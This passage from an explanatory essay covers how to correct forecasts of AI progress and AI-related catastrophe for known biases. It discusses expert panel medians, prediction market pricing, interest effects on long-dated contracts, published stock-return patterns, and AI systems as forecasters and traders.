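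The direction in which to correct a forecast depends on which past bias is used. Experts on AI have tended to expect too little progress, and experts on democracy have tended to expect too much harm. A forecast of harm from AI progress has something in common with both, so the first bias would suggest raising it and the second would suggest lowering it.

The panel's forecasts of catastrophe show how the pace of progress affects them. The question concerned an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Experts gave these median probabilities:

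| Deadline | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose an analyst decides that the panel underrates the pace of progress, and raises the chance of the rapid scenario from 20% to 60%. If the only alternative is the slow scenario, the chance of catastrophe by 2050 rises from 1.8% to 3.4%. The risk doesn't quite double, even though the chance of rapid progress triples, because slow progress also carries some risk.

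This calculation does not change the 1% and 5% figures, which account for most of the disagreement. Those figures depend on whether companies can control their systems, how governments respond and whether a catastrophe could kill so many people. An expert's error on a coding benchmark is not evidence about any of these questions, and in the 2022 tournament short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk. Panellists on both sides agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed that many people.

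Extremizing works no better for extinction-level risk than in the earlier example of a 3% forecast. With a factor of 1.73, it lowers the table's 10% to 2% if the baseline is 50% and raises it to 39% if the baseline is 1%.

The question about smaller disasters will produce evidence sooner, but still slowly. If such an event happens by 2050, the median panellist gives a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance of such an event by 2050 gives about a 16% chance by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Even if these forecasts are exactly right, there is about a 69% chance that no such event happens by 2035.

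## Prediction markets: prices that traders correct themselves

A survey panellist who thinks the rest of the panel is biased can do little except answer accurately, but a trader in a prediction market can make money from other people's errors, and those trades move the forecast. A typical "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, while a "no" contract pays $1 if it doesn't happen. If "yes" costs 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so they buy, which raises the price. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% buys "no" at 70 cents, which lowers the price of "yes". Trading slows when few people still expect a profit, so observers read a price of 30 cents as a 30% probability.

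Traders can profit from a known bias. Suppose AI contracts priced at 30 cents have paid out only 25% of the time. Buying "no" costs 70 cents per contract and returns 75 cents on average, a gain of 7%. Traders who notice will keep buying "no" until "yes" costs about 25 cents. An analyst who still subtracts 5 points to correct for the old bias then gets 20%, which is 5 points too low.

In a survey, a bias shrinks only if many panellists change their answers, but a few traders with enough money could remove one from a market. They have no financial reason to correct a bias smaller than the cost of trading. If fees and the gap between buying and selling prices come to 2 cents a contract, nobody profits from correcting a 1-cent error.

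### What happened to stock patterns after publication

The best measurements of this process come from the stock market. The economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied what happened to patterns in stock returns after academics published them. An early draft of their study covered 82 patterns from 68 studies (Fortune, 2012). According to McLean, investors read the papers and trade on the patterns, which moves prices and makes the patterns less profitable.

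The final version, *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), covers 97 patterns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower than in the original studies after each study's data ended but before its publication, and 58% lower after publication.

The first drop can't come from people reading the published paper. Researchers who search through many patterns will find some that arose by chance, and those fade in new data even if no investor hears of them. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that chance could explain and attribute the other 32 points to informed trading. If chance explains the whole 26%, the real pattern was 74% as large as the published one. Investors then removed 32 of those 74 points, so the self-correction share λ is 0.43. If chance explains none of it, investors removed all 58 points and λ is 0.58.

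The stock return patterns kept 42% of their published size, so that was the best share to carry forward. An analyst who expected them to continue in full would have been off by 58% of the published size, somewhat worse than the 42% error from expecting no pattern at all. The patterns stayed stronger among stocks that were hard to trade or risky to hold.

Fewer people probably look for biases in AI contracts than in stocks. According to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything*, sports account for about 90% of trading on Kalshi, a US exchange. Sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for more than 80% on Polymarket, its main rival.

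### A million resolved forecasts

In the largest check of such forecasts, Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead (PNAS, 2026) compared 1,014,122 forecasts with what happened. The forecasts came from Kalshi, Polymarket, Metaculus and the play-money market Manifold, and were made hours to years ahead. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the study's main finding that the forecasts were well calibrated overall.

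NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an Israeli news report on the study, adds that this was already true after the first quarter of a contract's life. The forecasts became more accurate later mainly because participants got better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The exceptions were forecasts about military conflicts, international relations and technology, which were too high, and forecasts about elections, which were too low.

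The technology error is in the opposite direction from that of LEAP's panel, which mostly underestimated AI benchmark scores. Both errors can occur because contracts are usually about whether something notable will happen by a deadline, while the panel's benchmark questions are about how high a score will go. An analyst who raised the price of a technology contract because AI experts had underestimated benchmarks would probably make the price less accurate.

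The result for technology as a whole may not hold for AI, and a ten-year average can hide a bias that changes direction. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) splits Metaculus questions into those that resolved before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. On technology questions, the crowd's forecasts were 25 points too high before the launch and 8 points too low after it. Subtracting the old bias would have made the later forecasts 33 points too low. But these figures rest on only 16 questions before the launch and 8 after it. If one of those 8 had resolved "no" instead of "yes", the later forecasts would have been 4 points too high.

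Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a forecast is useful. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) describes a market that prices every sports team at 50%. Half the teams win, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but its prices give no information about which team will win. Decker therefore compares Brier scores, and finds that prediction markets consistently beat the other forecasts he tried, except those from sports betting markets.

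Decker also tested whether more money makes a price more accurate. Comparing big markets with small ones can't settle this, because people bet most on events that interest them, and those may be easier or harder to predict. He used traders' luck instead. Suppose two Polymarket users take opposite sides of an election at even odds, and one usually bets on the weather and the other on basketball. The winner tends to spend more on their usual subject, so chance decides whether weather or basketball markets get the extra money.

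In the short run, these windfalls changed neither prices nor accuracy. Decker thinks markets may still improve if people who expect them to grow build better forecasting methods. But an analyst can't assume that a heavily traded market's price is unbiased.

### Events that could happen early

The format of technology questions may explain part of their bias. If a question asks whether AI will do something by December, "yes" could arrive in March, but "no" usually can't arrive before the deadline. *Time preference effects in forecasting* works out how this affects forecasters who prefer to be rewarded sooner. In its simplest model, the event can happen at an earlier or a later date, and the forecaster gets a Brier score as soon as the answer is clear. The best forecast to give is then

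G = (q + e × r) / (1 + e × r)

where q is the forecaster's honest probability, e is the chance that the event happens at the earlier date, and r is the extra value the forecaster places on an earlier score. If q is 30%, e is 20% and r is 10%, the best forecast is 31.4%. The exaggeration disappears if the forecaster is patient or the event can't happen early.

The paper tests this on Metaculus, where forecasters earn points instead of trading. It uses forecasts on 775 questions with fixed dates and 798 about events that could happen early, made by 202 people who had answered many of both. It compares each person's forecasts on the two types of question, with weights that balance the topics. For events that happened 30% of the time, the average forecast was 32.9% when the date was fixed and 36.4% when the event could happen early.

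Impatience may not fully explain the gap. To produce a gap that large, forecasters in the model must value an early score at least 17% more than a late one, yet half of the forecasts were for less than four months ahead. The paper's evidence against other explanations is that people's forecasts were too low when a question asked whether something would *not* happen. But people who expect too much change would make the same error, and the ACE volunteers did expect too much change on questions with deadlines.

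An analyst can correct for a question's format without knowing why it biases forecasts. The paper's regression implies multiplying a forecast about an event that could happen early by 0.94 and then subtracting 4 percentage points, so 50% becomes 43%. On a question with a fixed date, 50% becomes 48%. These adjustments are based on individual forecasters and may not suit the crowd's median. Only 3% of the forecasts about events that could happen early concerned AI. The bias may also be larger on longer-running questions, most of which were still open.

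The paper's preferred fix is to change the questions. Organisers could ask whether AI will have done something by 1 January and give no points until that day, which removes the reward for an early "yes". But forecasters may care little about a score that is years away. Paying more for later scores would require knowing how impatient each forecaster is, and paying nothing would remove a reason to be careful.

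### Contracts that take ten years to pay

Real-money traders also care about timing, because money in a contract can't earn interest elsewhere. If they could earn 5% a year elsewhere and the platform pays no interest, a dollar in ten years is worth 61 cents today. For an event with a 30% chance of happening, a "yes" contract paying a dollar in ten years is therefore worth 30% of that, or 18 cents, and a "no" contract is worth 70%, or 43 cents.

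Buying "yes" makes sense only if it costs less than 18 cents. Buying "no" makes sense only if it costs less than 43 cents, which means that "yes" costs more than 57. At any price between 18 and 57 cents, a trader who knows that the true chance is 30% can't profit by holding a contract to the end. For an interest rate i and a wait of T years, the range is

q / (1 + i)^T ≤ price ≤ 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + i)^T

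The range is much narrower if the platform pays interest on money held in contracts. The table shows both cases for an event with a 30% chance, assuming traders can still earn 5% elsewhere. The last row shows roughly the wait for a contract on 2050.

| Years until payment | Platform pays no interest | Platform pays 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29%–33% | 30%–31% |
| 5 | 24%–45% | 29%–33% |
| 10 | 18%–57% | 27%–36% |
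| 24 | 9%–78% | 24%–44% |

An analyst knows the price and must infer the probability. If a ten-year contract pays no interest, a price of 40 cents is consistent with any probability from 2% to 65%.

Kalshi began paying interest on cash and open positions in 2024. Polymarket introduced a similar payment in 2025, but only for selected long-running contracts. Both rates started at about 4% and can change, so an analyst needs the current rate for each contract. Manifold went back to using only play money in early 2026, according to Ross Dawson's *Prediction markets*. Its users don't give up any real interest, but they can't use play money held in a ten-year contract for other bets.

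A trader can sell before the payout. Someone who buys "yes" at 20 cents and sells it at 30 a year later earns 50%. This narrows the range if traders expect others to agree with them soon, but in a thin market, where few people trade, they may not find a buyer.

The interest traders give up while waiting affects low prices even over a few months. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (June 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year. The price rose to 19 cents after an outbreak on a cruise ship, then fell to 5. With about seven months left and no interest paid on the contract, the price could have stayed near 3 cents even if traders were certain there would be no declaration. A contract on a rare AI accident would have the same problem, so an analyst shouldn't read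 a price of 3 cents as a 3% risk.

A contract on human extinction can't work, because nobody would be alive to collect on "yes". However likely extinction is, "yes" is worthless to a trader who wants the payout, while "no" pays in every case in which anyone can collect. Without interest, "no" on a ten-year contract is worth 61 cents today, so the price of "yes" could be anything from zero to 39 cents, whether the true risk is 1% or 50%. With full interest, the price would fall to about zero in both cases. The error wouldn't show up in resolved contracts either, since every contract that resolves while people are alive resolves "no". Forecasters on Metaculus have the same problem with their scores.

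### Traders that are AI systems

AI systems could remove known biases faster than people do, since they can check thousands of contracts. Their forecasting results improved quickly in 2026. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that makes AI forecasters, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The founder of another company told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If that is true, Kalshi's prices contained large errors, and the AI's trades would have helped to reduce them.

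Other evidence suggests that market prices have not reflected all the information that AI can find. In 2025, *AIA Forecaster* was less accurate than prices in liquid markets, where people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. But combining its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. Anyone with a similar system can now trade on the difference between its forecasts and the prices, so adding the same AI forecasts to today's prices may improve accuracy less.

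AI traders could also introduce a new bias if they make the same mistakes as each other. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for overlapping evidence, three such models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 1.3.

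The correlation overstates how similar the models' judgement is, because every forecast error includes the surprise in the outcome, which is the same for all forecasters. In Aldous's model tournament, the errors of two forecasters who were each off by 15 points for unrelated reasons would have a correlation of 0.88. All three models leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. But the models are old and answered from the question's text without searching for news.

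Traders biased towards "yes" lose money. Suppose an AI trader's forecasts are 10 points too high, and it keeps paying 40 cents for $1 contracts that pay out 30% of the time. It loses on average a quarter of the money it bets, while AI traders that correct the bias gain. Biased traders should soon have little money left to move prices on short contracts, but on ten-year contracts they could keep pushing prices up for years before losing anything.

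AI could also influence a crowd without trading, if people ask a model before they forecast. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected from both moving towards the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covers the first months of ChatGPT, when far fewer people used such models.

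If traders and forecasters increasingly rely on the same few models, their evidence will overlap more, and an extremizing factor estimated from earlier forecasts will be too large. An analyst can't detect this from the number of traders, which may rise at the same time.

### Which forecasts to correct, and with what data

No correction is a sensible default for a liquid AI market that resolves within months, such as a contract on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of the month. To justify a correction, an analyst needs outcomes, trading costs, and prices from a fixed time before each deadline, such as 30 days. The data should include only contracts whose deadlines have passed. Otherwise, they would include events that happened early but leave out contracts still open, which would make prices look too low.

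The record would also have to be long, because detecting a 3-point bias in contracts priced around 30 cents takes about 930 independent outcomes. AI contracts often depend on the same few new models, so their outcomes often aren't independent. The analyst should estimate the bias on older contracts and test it on newer ones, since traders may have removed it in between. Small bets on the correction would also test it out of sample, with trading costs included.

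Subtracting a past bias from the price of a thin market that resolves in ten years is pointless, because that price is not a precise probability. The analyst should instead turn it into a range of probabilities, using the interest rates on and off the platform, the time until payment, and the current prices to buy and sell. If the platform pays little interest, the range will usually be too wide to help. A survey median may then be a better starting point, even though nobody has scored the survey's long-run forecasts either. These market prices would improve more if platforms paid market interest on deposits than they would from any statistical correction.

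Metaculus leaves more room for correction than a market does, because no trader profits from removing the crowd's bias. A forecaster who spots the bias earns points by answering accurately, but one answer barely moves a median of hundreds. The lack of money doesn't by itself make forecasts worse. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, cites his own experiment from more than 20 years ago as evidence that real money isn't necessary. In the ACE tournament, statistically corrected team polls beat a market.

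To correct Metaculus forecasts, an analyst needs resolved AI questions, sorted by whether the event could happen early, with the crowd's forecast at several dates. The analyst also has to know whether Metaculus has already weighted and extremized those forecasts, to avoid extremizing them twice.
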